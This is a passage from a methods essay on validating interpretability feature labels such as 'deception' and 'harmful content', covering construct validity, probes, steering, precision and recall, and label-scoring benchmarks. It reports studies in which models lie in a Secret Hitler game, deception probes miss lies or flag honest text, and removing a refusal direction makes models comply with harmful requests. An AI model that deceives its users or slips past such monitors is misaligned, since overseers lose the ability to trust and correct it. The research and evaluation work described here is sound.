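| Trait | As rated by peers | As measured by word association |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.80 (reliability of the rating) | 0.12 |
| Courtesy | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Poise | 0.65 | 0.08 |
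| School drive | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Children whose peers rated them as honest were also rated polite and hard-working by the same peers. The peer ratings of honesty barely agreed with the word-association scores for honesty, and agreed slightly better with the word-association scores for courtesy and school drive. The children probably gave classmates they liked high marks for everything, so the peer ratings alone don't show that honest children are courteous.

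Campbell and Fiske conclude that every score reflects both a trait and a method, and the same is true of features. Two features from one SAE, labelled "deception" and "manipulation", may both fire more in long responses. If training then makes responses longer, both features will fire more, so their agreement is weak evidence that either label is right. Better evidence would come from a different method, such as human judges who read the transcripts and know the facts of each case.

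The other method doesn't have to be perfect. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged heat by touch, and accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers later proved so much more consistent that people stopped treating touch as the standard.

Discriminant evidence can also put a rough limit on how well a feature measures its construct. Suppose a "deception" feature's average strength correlates at 0.6 with how much fiction a response contains, and deception, as the researchers define it, is unrelated to fiction. Then at least 36% of the reliable variation in the feature ($0.6^2$) is irrelevant to deception. Cronbach and Meehl use the same calculation for a test of creativity that correlates with knowledge of arithmetic.

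### Whether the attribute causes the reading

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that this tradition relies too much on correlation. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

Suppose a model lies mainly when it discusses money. A feature that fires on financial topics will correlate with lying, perhaps on several datasets, even though lying doesn't cause it to fire. If post-training stops the model from lying, the feature will still fire whenever money comes up.

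To test whether lying causes the feature to fire, researchers can change whether the model is lying and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, the model could read in a document that a safe is empty in one conversation and full in another, then tell the user "The safe is empty" in both. If the feature fires equally in both, it is not responding to the lie.

Steering tests causation in the opposite direction, from the feature to the model's behaviour. A feature could be a good sign of lying and have no effect on it, just as a thermometer shows how warm a room is but warming its bulb does not heat the room. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for controlling it. A failed steering experiment therefore doesn't rule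 out using the feature as a detector.

The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. A language model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", and its answers may pass the usual statistical checks. But Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that these checks don't establish what, if anything, the score refers to inside the model. Freiesleben thinks Borsboom and colleagues' account is too demanding for current research on language models, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Interpretability research could in principle show that a construct exists inside a model, but he says its clearest results so far concern narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

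How serious this problem is depends on the claim. Researchers can easily check whether a text mentions fraud, then change the text and see whether a feature responds. It is much harder to determine whether a model has a trait called honesty, and the label "honesty" could refer either to something in the text or to a trait of the model.

### What "honesty" and "harmfulness" can mean

An "honesty" or "deception" feature might track at least four things:

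- **Text about honesty.** An essay on perjury is about dishonesty, though every sentence in it may be true.
- **True statements.** A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, says something false without lying.
- **A speaker's sincerity.** The speaker may be a user or a character in a story. A con man in a novel is insincere, but the novelist deceives nobody.
- **The model's own disposition.** This is how readily the model itself misleads people.

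A disposition is a tendency across many situations, whereas a feature has a strength at a single token. Cronbach and Meehl describe a trait by saying that people who have it will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way with some probability. For a model $M$, one could write its disposition to mislead as

$$D(M) = \sum_s w_s\, P(M \text{ misleads} \mid s)$$

where $s$ runs over the situations of interest and the weight $w_s$ says how much each one counts. No activation on one text can equal this number. At best, a feature could detect each act of misleading as it happens, and researchers could then count those acts over a suitable set of situations.

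A model can also have a concept of deception without tending to deceive. Honesty training might even strengthen the concept, since a model needs it to detect when its own draft is misleading.

Labels about harm are ambiguous in a similar way, as these cases illustrate.

| What happens | Harmful topic | Harmful request | Harmful answer | Impulse to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks why treaties ban nerve gas, and the model explains | Yes | No | No | No |
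| A user asks how to make nerve gas, and the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A user asks how to make nerve gas, and the model gives instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent or too weak |
| A user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the model refuses | No | No | No | Yes |
| A parent asks about a child's medicine, and the model recommends a dangerous dose | No | No | Yes | No |

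Good safety training should make a model give fewer harmful answers and refuse harmful requests more often, without making it refuse ordinary requests more often. It doesn't affect what users ask. If a feature labelled "harmful content" grows stronger, we can't tell from the label alone whether the model has become better at recognising dangerous requests or is giving more dangerous answers.

Refusal, at least, seems partly separable from the rest of a model's behavior. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in several open models that controls refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general tests stayed close to normal.

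### Predictions for a "deception" feature

Researchers can test the differences between these constructs once they write down how a feature should respond to particular texts. The table gives predictions for four things a "deception" feature might track.

| Text | Deception as a topic | False statements | A speaker who means to mislead | The model misleading its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lie:** the model says it ran the tests, though its log says otherwise | Quiet | Fires | Fires | Fires |
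| **News story:** a true report of a fraud trial | Fires | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Sarcasm:** "Wonderful, they've cancelled my flight again" | Quiet | Fires | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Fiction:** a character in a story lies to the police about where he was | May fire | Fires | Fires | Quiet |
| **Honest mistake:** the model names Sydney as Australia's capital because it learned the wrong answer | Quiet | Fires | Quiet | Quiet |

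A feature that fires on lies and stays quiet on recipes and weather reports could fit any of the last three columns. The tests need to include sarcasm and honest mistakes to rule out a feature for false statements, and fiction to rule out one for insincere characters. They also need to include truthful answers to the questions that the model lied about, since otherwise the feature might be responding to the questions. A real study should define "fires" and "quiet" with numerical thresholds, such as firing on at least 80% of lies and at most 5% of sarcastic remarks.

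Gupta and colleagues recommend much the same procedure for any study of human-like misbehaviour. Researchers should define the behaviour in measurable terms, list the near misses that the definition excludes, and write down two to five other explanations for the pattern they expect.

Honest mistakes are difficult to identify because one has to know what information the model had. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive. In 27 of them (18%), at least one version of the prompt omitted the fact that the model was supposed to be lying about. In one, a client wants the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Nobody made the donation, but only the grader has that information. A model that hands over the certificate may be marked as deceptive when it has only relied on what its client said. If a deception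 feature did not activate in this scenario, it would appear to have missed a lie, even though there might have been no lie to detect.

### Lies that deception features missed

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests labelled features on actual lies. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which team they belong to. The model reads an invented transcript of the first rounds and learns that it is the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players then demand to know its team. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The game has a law against lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

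All 38 models tested lied at least once, but this is weak evidence of how often each model lies, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 19% chance of lying at least once in 2 trials and a 96% chance in 30. The lying didn't depend on the political theme, since all six models tested on a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

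DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at automatically labelled features in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies, and only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

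Failing to fire on a bluff in a party game counts more heavily against some of these labels than others. A feature for misinformation in the news has no reason to fire there, but a feature for "deception and manipulation" should, unless bluffing is not deception when everyone knows the rules. A definition should settle that question in advance. The "secrecy in interactions" feature did fire, but this may not mean much, because the whole game is about secret roles and the feature might fire just as strongly when a model tells the truth.

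They also tried steering, this time in Llama 3.3 70B. They turned more than 100 features with deception-related labels down and up as far as the software allowed. The model still claimed "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a banana feature with the same software could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some concepts.

Together, these results suggest that a "deception" label is a poor guide to whether a feature is related to the model's own lies. They also make the absence of deception features from the Sonnet 4.5 results less reassuring. But the inactive and steered features came from different models and different dictionaries, so no single feature failed both tests. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ask for larger studies.

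They had more success on another task, in which a model decides whether to trade on inside information. Over 149 prompts, SAE activations separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. They took this as a sign that SAEs capture "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". But the features that differed most had labels that describe topics, such as "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains more text about trading than one that declines, so a difference in topic alone could separate the two groups.

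### Honest text that deception probes flagged

Gupta and colleagues tested for the opposite error, false alarms on honest text, using probes instead of SAE features. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from examples they have sorted, here into honest and deceptive. Researchers choose the concept before training a probe, so it might fit the concept better than an SAE feature, which they label after training.

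The two probes came from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs in which the model followed instructions to complete a fact honestly or deceptively, and the other on roleplays in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues ran both on text that resembles deception but misleads nobody, and measured how often each probe classified it as deceptive.

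| Honest text | Share flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor reciting a lie | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the roleplay probe, 4% for the other |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect an intent to deceive. The probes may instead respond to roleplay, false statements or deception as a topic. The low rates for paraphrase and translation are some evidence against the topic explanation, because those texts repeat a lie almost in full. The alien results are harder to interpret. In the one example the paper prints, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country, so there was no falsehood for a probe to detect.

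Both probes are meant to detect deception, but they disagree about the medieval peasant and almost every similar text. This illustrates how the training examples define the construct. Every lie in the roleplay data came from a character, and the probe trained on it flags a peasant who sincerely believes in evil spirits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other probes may do better and that SAE features may make different mistakes.

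False alarms like these can lead to a wrong conclusion about training. Suppose a model lies in 2 of every 100 responses both before and after post-training, while its sarcastic responses rise from 5 to 15. A detector that catches every lie, flags 90% of the sarcasm and makes no other errors will flag 6.5 responses per 100 before post-training and 15.5 after, so measured deception more than doubles even though the rate of lying hasn't changed.

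### Definitions hidden in the selection

Researchers sometimes define a construct unintentionally through the data they use to pick features. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) look for "helpful" and "harmful" features using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired answers with the one people preferred marked. They call a feature "helpful-preferring" if its average activation is much higher on the preferred answers, and "harmful-preferring" if it is much higher on the rejected ones.

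People reject answers for many reasons. In HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, the rejected answer may be merely vague or wrong. In its harmlessness comparisons, the preferred answer may be a refusal, which is harmless but not very helpful. A "harmful" feature chosen using these comparisons could be tracking vagueness, and a "helpful" one could be tracking refusals.

Zeng and colleagues tested their features by steering Llama 3.2 1B and having GPT-4o compare the steered responses with the originals, on 50 prompts for each feature and direction. GPT-4o preferred the steered response 62.5% of the time when they strengthened helpful features and 35.0% when they weakened them. For harmful features, the figures were 35.7% and 62.9%. All four results go in the expected direction, which wasn't true of any of the other four methods compared. But GPT-4o judged only which response was better, so the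 experiment has the same ambiguity as the selection. It supports the claim that these features affect how good the responses seem, but doesn't establish that weakening a "harmful" feature makes the model less harmful.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) does define deception, but oddly, as the intentional withholding of information because of explicit instructions. In the experiment, the model (Qwen3-4B) learns a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asks for the word. Revealing it counts as honest, and any other response counts as deceptive. But a model that replies "I can't tell you that" is keeping a secret, as a good assistant should, without deceiving anyone.

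Lim and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Starting from words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompts, they traced connections between features, noted those related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept the ones that changed the result when steered. Of the 112 entries on their list, only two have labels containing the word "deception". Other labels include "negation", "data privacy", "access and permissions" and "disclosure". One feature appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". They acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that their selection may be biased.

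If someone used this list to compare two checkpoints and found that the "deception features" had grown stronger, training might have made the model more careful with passwords rather than more deceptive, even though more deception would be the natural interpretation.

### When a narrow feature is enough

Lim and colleagues' own results support the reply that a feature can be useful without measuring deception in general. When the researchers turned down the ten features that appeared most often, the model revealed its secret word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning down just two of them together, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the same effect, whereas other pairs from the top ten worked only 45.8% of the time on average. Turning all ten up worked less well. The model then withheld the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed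 it, and revealed it in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it.

This is good evidence for the narrow claim that certain features help this model withhold a word when instructed to hide it. Gupta and colleagues similarly accept that a study can establish a narrow cause without first showing any wider harm. They distinguish claims about what a model does, the effects of its behaviour and the causes inside the model.

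The narrow claim can also support a modest conclusion about training. If the "obscuring information" feature were less active on prompts like these after post-training, a developer would have reason to suspect that the model had become worse at keeping passwords secret, and could test this by giving the model a password to protect and then asking for it.

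## Measuring how well a label fits its feature

Once researchers have defined a concept, they can count how often a feature fires in the right places. Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the concept is present. Recall is the share of the places with the concept where the feature fires. With $F$ for "the feature fires" and $C$ for "the concept is present":

$$\text{precision} = P(C \mid F) \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = P(F \mid C)$$

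### A feature for a rare concept

Suppose a concept is present in 1% of passages, and a feature fires on 70% of those and on 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the counts are:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 70 | 198 | 268 |
| Feature stays quiet | 30 | 9,702 | 9,732 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 70%, but precision is $0.007/0.0268$, or about 26%. The feature rarely fires on a passage that lacks the concept, but such passages are so common that false positives outnumber true positives.

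Someone who looks only at the strongest firings may miss this. If the mistaken firings are mostly weak, the top 40 excerpts could all match the label and contain no evidence for a labelling model that three in four firings have another cause.

Low precision can make a concept seem to have become more common during training when it hasn't. For example, if the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to about 3.4% at a later checkpoint, the feature would fire on 402 of these passages instead of 268, a 50% increase, even if the concept were no more common. Low recall can hide a real increase if it occurs in cases the feature misses. Deception features, for instance, stayed inactive during most of the lies in DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game.

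### Papers that swap the two names

These definitions treat the feature as a detector of the concept, as *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does. Some papers instead treat the label as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) does this, as does *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) when it compares groups of scoring methods to precision and recall.

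| Quantity | Feature as detector | Oikarinen and colleagues | Boggust and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the places where the feature fires, the share with the concept | Precision | "Recall" | "Akin to recall" |
| Of the places with the concept, the share where the feature fires | Recall | "Precision" | "Akin to precision" |

A reader who misses the swap will misidentify which error a label makes. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two errors with pictures of six animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit in the network responds only to the three pets. The table lists the precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) of four possible labels, with the feature as the detector, and the F1 score, a common way to combine the two: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

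| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A label that is too narrow lowers precision, and one that is too broad lowers recall. For a feature that responds to pets, precision alone cannot distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "cat".

### Scoring a label on existing text

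The oldest automated method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used to score their neuron explanations. A language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This uses more information than a yes-or-no test, but it takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts per feature. Often half of these are the texts where the feature fires most strongly and half are random, so the score mostly reflects the label's precision at the feature's strongest firings.

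Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found relatively low F1 scores among explanations with very high simulation scores. Puri and colleagues found something similar in labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The labels came from a model that its developers had trained on labels with high simulation scores. Many of the neurons fired strongly on text unrelated to their labels, and this problem was worse than average among the 10% with the best simulation scores.

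Paulo and colleagues use a simpler method called detection. A judge, usually a language model, reads the label and a mixture of texts, then decides which texts match the label. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on texts where the feature fires and its accuracy on texts where it doesn't. Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fired on those tokens. For both methods, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

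Detection catches low precision reasonably well, but it can miss very low recall. Suppose fraud appears in 1% of passages, and a feature fires on a tenth of those and on nothing else. A perfect judge given the label "fraud" will accept every passage where the feature fires. It will also accept the fraud passages where the feature doesn't fire, but these are less than 1% of all the passages where it doesn't fire. The detection score is therefore about 99.5%, even though the feature misses 90% of the fraud passages.

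### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures for this kind of insensitivity. They used units in image and language models whose correct concept was known, and data marked to show where that concept was present. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the marks at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added marks at random until there were twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in an idealised simulation.

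The table shows how often some of the measures fell in real networks.

| Measure | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (their "recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall (their "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation, half on top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
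| Correlation, random texts | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

The only other measures that passed were cosine similarity and intersection over union, which is the number of places where the feature fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where either is true. Correlation passed on random texts but failed when half the sample came from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, so the choice of texts can matter as much as the formula.

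Most of the failures come from rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except precision passed the extra labels test in the idealised simulation. SAE features fire rarely by design, so they are close to the worst case. However, Oikarinen and colleagues didn't run the tests on SAE features, and they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Their most common advice for a failing measure is not to rely on it alone.

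### Scoring a label on new text

Another approach is to have a language model write texts that fit the label and check whether the feature fires on them. This estimates recall, at least for the kind of text a language model writes when given the label. It doesn't show what else makes the feature fire. If the pet unit were labeled "dog", every new text about dogs would activate it and the label would look perfect.

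*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a lenient test. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five, so one strong activation among them can be enough.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, report this input test alongside a stricter measure, the share of new texts that trigger the feature. They also report Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test. In that test, a judge reads text that the model wrote while researchers amplified the feature, and text from the same treatment of two random features, and has to pick the set that fits the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

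| Source of the labels | New texts that trigger the feature | Labels that pass the input test | Labels that pass the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 21% | 63% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 77% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 77% | 71% |

The same default labels, which many people see first when they look up a feature, seem mediocre on the input test and poor on the stricter test. Across the six layers that He and colleagues tested in three models, texts written from these labels triggered the feature between 16% and 38% of the time. Better labelling models improved results a great deal on the stricter test but hardly at all on the output test in this layer.

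Some labels sound reasonable but fail. GPT-5 described one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence about an analyst who checks the figures, signs the report and sends it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer labeled the same feature as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles activated it about four times as strongly as anything in Neuronpedia's records.

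SAEExplainer is a language model that receives a feature's direction and writes a label for it. He and colleagues trained it by having it propose several labels per feature, having another model write texts from each label, and rewarding the label whose texts activated the feature most strongly. This reward is much like the measure on which SAEExplainer does best. It doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so the feature labeled "film titles with 'Hates'" might also activate on other things. The gains on the output test are more reassuring, because the training didn't reward them directly.

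### Features that miss cases like their own examples

When a text written from a label fails to activate a feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by testing the feature without its label. They show a language model 15 excerpts that activate the feature and ask it for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, which is its recall for whatever the excerpts have in common.

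The method was applied to a dictionary of about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but good interpretability scores didn't guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so a measured sensitivity of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.76.

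To check that the new texts were fair tests, human raters compared each text with the feature's real excerpts without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine excerpts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Developers often want large dictionaries because these contain more specific features, but a narrow "deception" feature from one may miss more of the cases its label describes.

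These averages are probably too favourable. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired when the text was cut to a short excerpt. This excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. A feature for the model's own deception might well be rare and depend on a long conversation, in which case the study would have excluded it.

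High sensitivity also doesn't mean high recall for the label. A feature might have a sensitivity of 1 because it fires on every request about explosives, but be labeled "harmful requests", which also covers requests that don't activate it. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments. When they added automatic labels to the instructions for writing new texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

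### FADE's four scores

Puri and colleagues' FADE gives each label four scores, so that a failure on one can point to a particular problem.

**Clarity** is about whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare them with random natural texts:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_{\text{label}} > a_{\text{random}}) - 1\,\right|$$

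Here $a_{\text{label}}$ is the feature's activation on a text written from the label, and $a_{\text{random}}$ is its activation on a random text. A score of 0 means that the activations are no higher on one kind of text than on the other. Like other tests on new text, clarity can miss that a label is too narrow. If pets appear in 1% of random texts and a feature fires equally on all of those texts and on no others, the labels "pets" and "dogs" both have a clarity of 0.98.

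**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts only. The researchers pick some texts that activate the feature most strongly and others that activate it less strongly. A judge rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers drop the texts rated 1 and compare the feature's activations on texts rated 2 with those on texts rated 0.

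**Purity** is about whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It uses the same rated texts and measures average precision. The threshold for counting a feature as active starts at the highest activation and moves down. At each step $j$, precision $p_j$ counts in proportion to how much recall $r_j$ has grown:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Purity is the closest of the four scores to precision, but it does not estimate the fraction of all the feature's firings that match the label, because the sample contains a higher proportion of strong activations than ordinary text does.

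**Faithfulness** is about the feature's effect on what the model writes. Researchers set the feature to several strengths and have a judge count how often the concept appears in the continuations. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in at most 28% with it on, faithfulness is 0.2. A feature that strongly suppresses a concept can still score zero.

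Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because a model that writes about belts will mostly write about clothing. Averaging the scores would hide a problem with the label that is easy to fix once someone knows about it.

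The scores also rank labelling methods differently. These are averages for features from a dictionary of about 16,000 on Gemma 2 2B:

| Labelling method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words in the top texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Words that the feature promotes as output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
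| Puri and colleagues' own method | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Neuronpedia's labels score higher than the distinctive words on purity and lower on responsiveness. Compared with the promoted output words, they score lower on purity and higher on responsiveness, though the differences are small. Puri and colleagues' own method does best on three scores, but they had used FADE to improve its prompts, which gave it an advantage. In a dictionary four times as large, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and their other scores fell by less.

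Dropping the partial cases may make labels look better than they are. When GPT-4o rated a large set of texts against Neuronpedia labels, it put about 25,000 in the partial category and about 20,000 in the clear one. For a concept such as deception, the partial cases include half-truths and misleading omissions, which are the cases where a claim about training is likely to be disputed.

### What the feature reads and what it promotes

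FADE shows that a label based on output words can describe a feature's effects better but its triggers worse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern across several models. Labels written from top examples usually did better on the input test, and those from output words did better on the output test, often by large margins. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best.

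They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature in this last group fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

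In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature was labelled as mentions of notable places, organisations or events from its top examples, and as self-reflection and purpose from its output words. Two unrelated labels can therefore pass the same two tests for the same feature, which is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of what the feature means.

The gap may be wider late in the model. He et al. tested SAEExplainer's labels at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. Near the end of the model, over 80% of the labels still passed the input test, but the pass rate on the output test was at its lowest. A late-layer feature's label may therefore describe the text it responds to well but describe its effect on the model's output poorly. For a claim that training changed behaviour, an accurate description of the feature's effect on output matters more.

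### How far judges agree

Most of these scores depend on someone deciding whether a text or a label fits, so the judges need checking too. Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 90% of labels good, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 88% of the time, kappa is only 0.33.

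In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) had two researchers rate 25 labels that GPT-5.4-mini had written for features related to refusal. The mean rating was 0.76 out of 1, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.648. This is respectable agreement, but the sample is small. The raters could also agree and both be wrong, especially if they saw the same top examples.

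Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps experts find bad labels among 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has labels from three different language models and scores from three methods: detection, fuzzing and the similarity between the label and the texts. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the right kind of text but not which tokens matter. For example, the label "legal documents" would score this way for a feature that fires only on case numbers.

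Three experts used the tool to sort the features into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation", where a feature fires on examples with no coherent pattern. They labelled a small number by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. For all three experts, about half of the features were well explained and most of the others were noisy. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, and the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated these two categories.

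Kim and colleagues then compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Sorting by automated scores alone gave an average F1 of 0.36 across the categories and classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Single experts reached an F1 of 0.37 to 0.41, and the three together reached 0.62. The reference set contains many difficult features and rests largely on one person's judgment, so these figures don't give the error rate for an ordinary feature. But they suggest that a good automated score is weak evidence that a feature has a coherent meaning at all.

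The labels could also mislead the experts. Before looking at the texts, one expert read what the three labelling models agreed on, and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who looked at the texts first did not have this problem.

Model judges are cheaper, but when a concept is rare, even a low error rate on texts without it can produce many errors. In Puri and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4% of the texts where GPT-4o rated the concept absent. The other 6.6% is about 16,000 texts, nearly as many as the 20,000 where GPT-4o rated the concept clearly present. The two models agreed on only 44.8% of partial cases.

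### When one model writes and grades the labels

In many studies, the same model writes and judges the labels. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that labels distinguished a feature's strongest tokens from tokens where it didn't fire, with sensitivity and specificity around 0.9. GPT-4o wrote and graded those labels. Boggust and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for both jobs, and Kim and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B to write one of their three labels and to judge all three.

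A model might prefer labels in its own style, although Kim and colleagues argue that this matters less when the judge has to classify texts instead of rating a label's quality. It seems harder to avoid a misreading that the model repeats when it writes a label and when it judges it. If a model uses "deception" loosely, to include fiction and surprise parties, it may give that label to a feature that fires on surprise parties and later accept surprise parties as deception. The label will then score high even though a person who reads it will misunderstand the feature.

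Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of shared loose usage, but different families may have learned the same usage from similar text. A sample of human judgments is a better check. Tests on new text are less exposed to this risk because the feature's activation determines the result, but the model that writes the texts can still misread the label.

### A procedure for a single label

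The following procedure gives separate estimates of precision and recall for one label:

1. Write the label as a rule that two people could apply in the same way, and decide in advance how to treat borderline cases. Choose the unit (a token or a passage) and the strength above which the feature counts as firing.
2. Collect texts that the labelling model did not see. They should come from the setting of the eventual claim, since a label can fail on new data.
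3. For precision, sample texts from the whole range of activation strengths, including the weakest firings.
4. For recall, find texts with the concept without using the feature, for example in a dataset that people have already marked, and count how often the feature fires.
5. Add near misses, which resemble the concept and fall outside the definition. For deception, these include sarcasm, fiction and honest mistakes.
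6. Have at least two people judge a shared sample without seeing the activations or knowing what result anyone hopes for. If a model judges the rest, use one from a different family than the labelling model, and compare it with the people on the shared sample.
7. Report precision, recall and the firing rate on each kind of near miss, with confidence intervals.

The sample used to estimate precision needs weights. Suppose the feature in the first example has many weak firings and few strong ones, and judges read 50 texts from each of four bands.

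| Strength | Share of all firings | Texts that match the label | Contribution to precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 60% | 6 of 50 (12%) | 7.2% |
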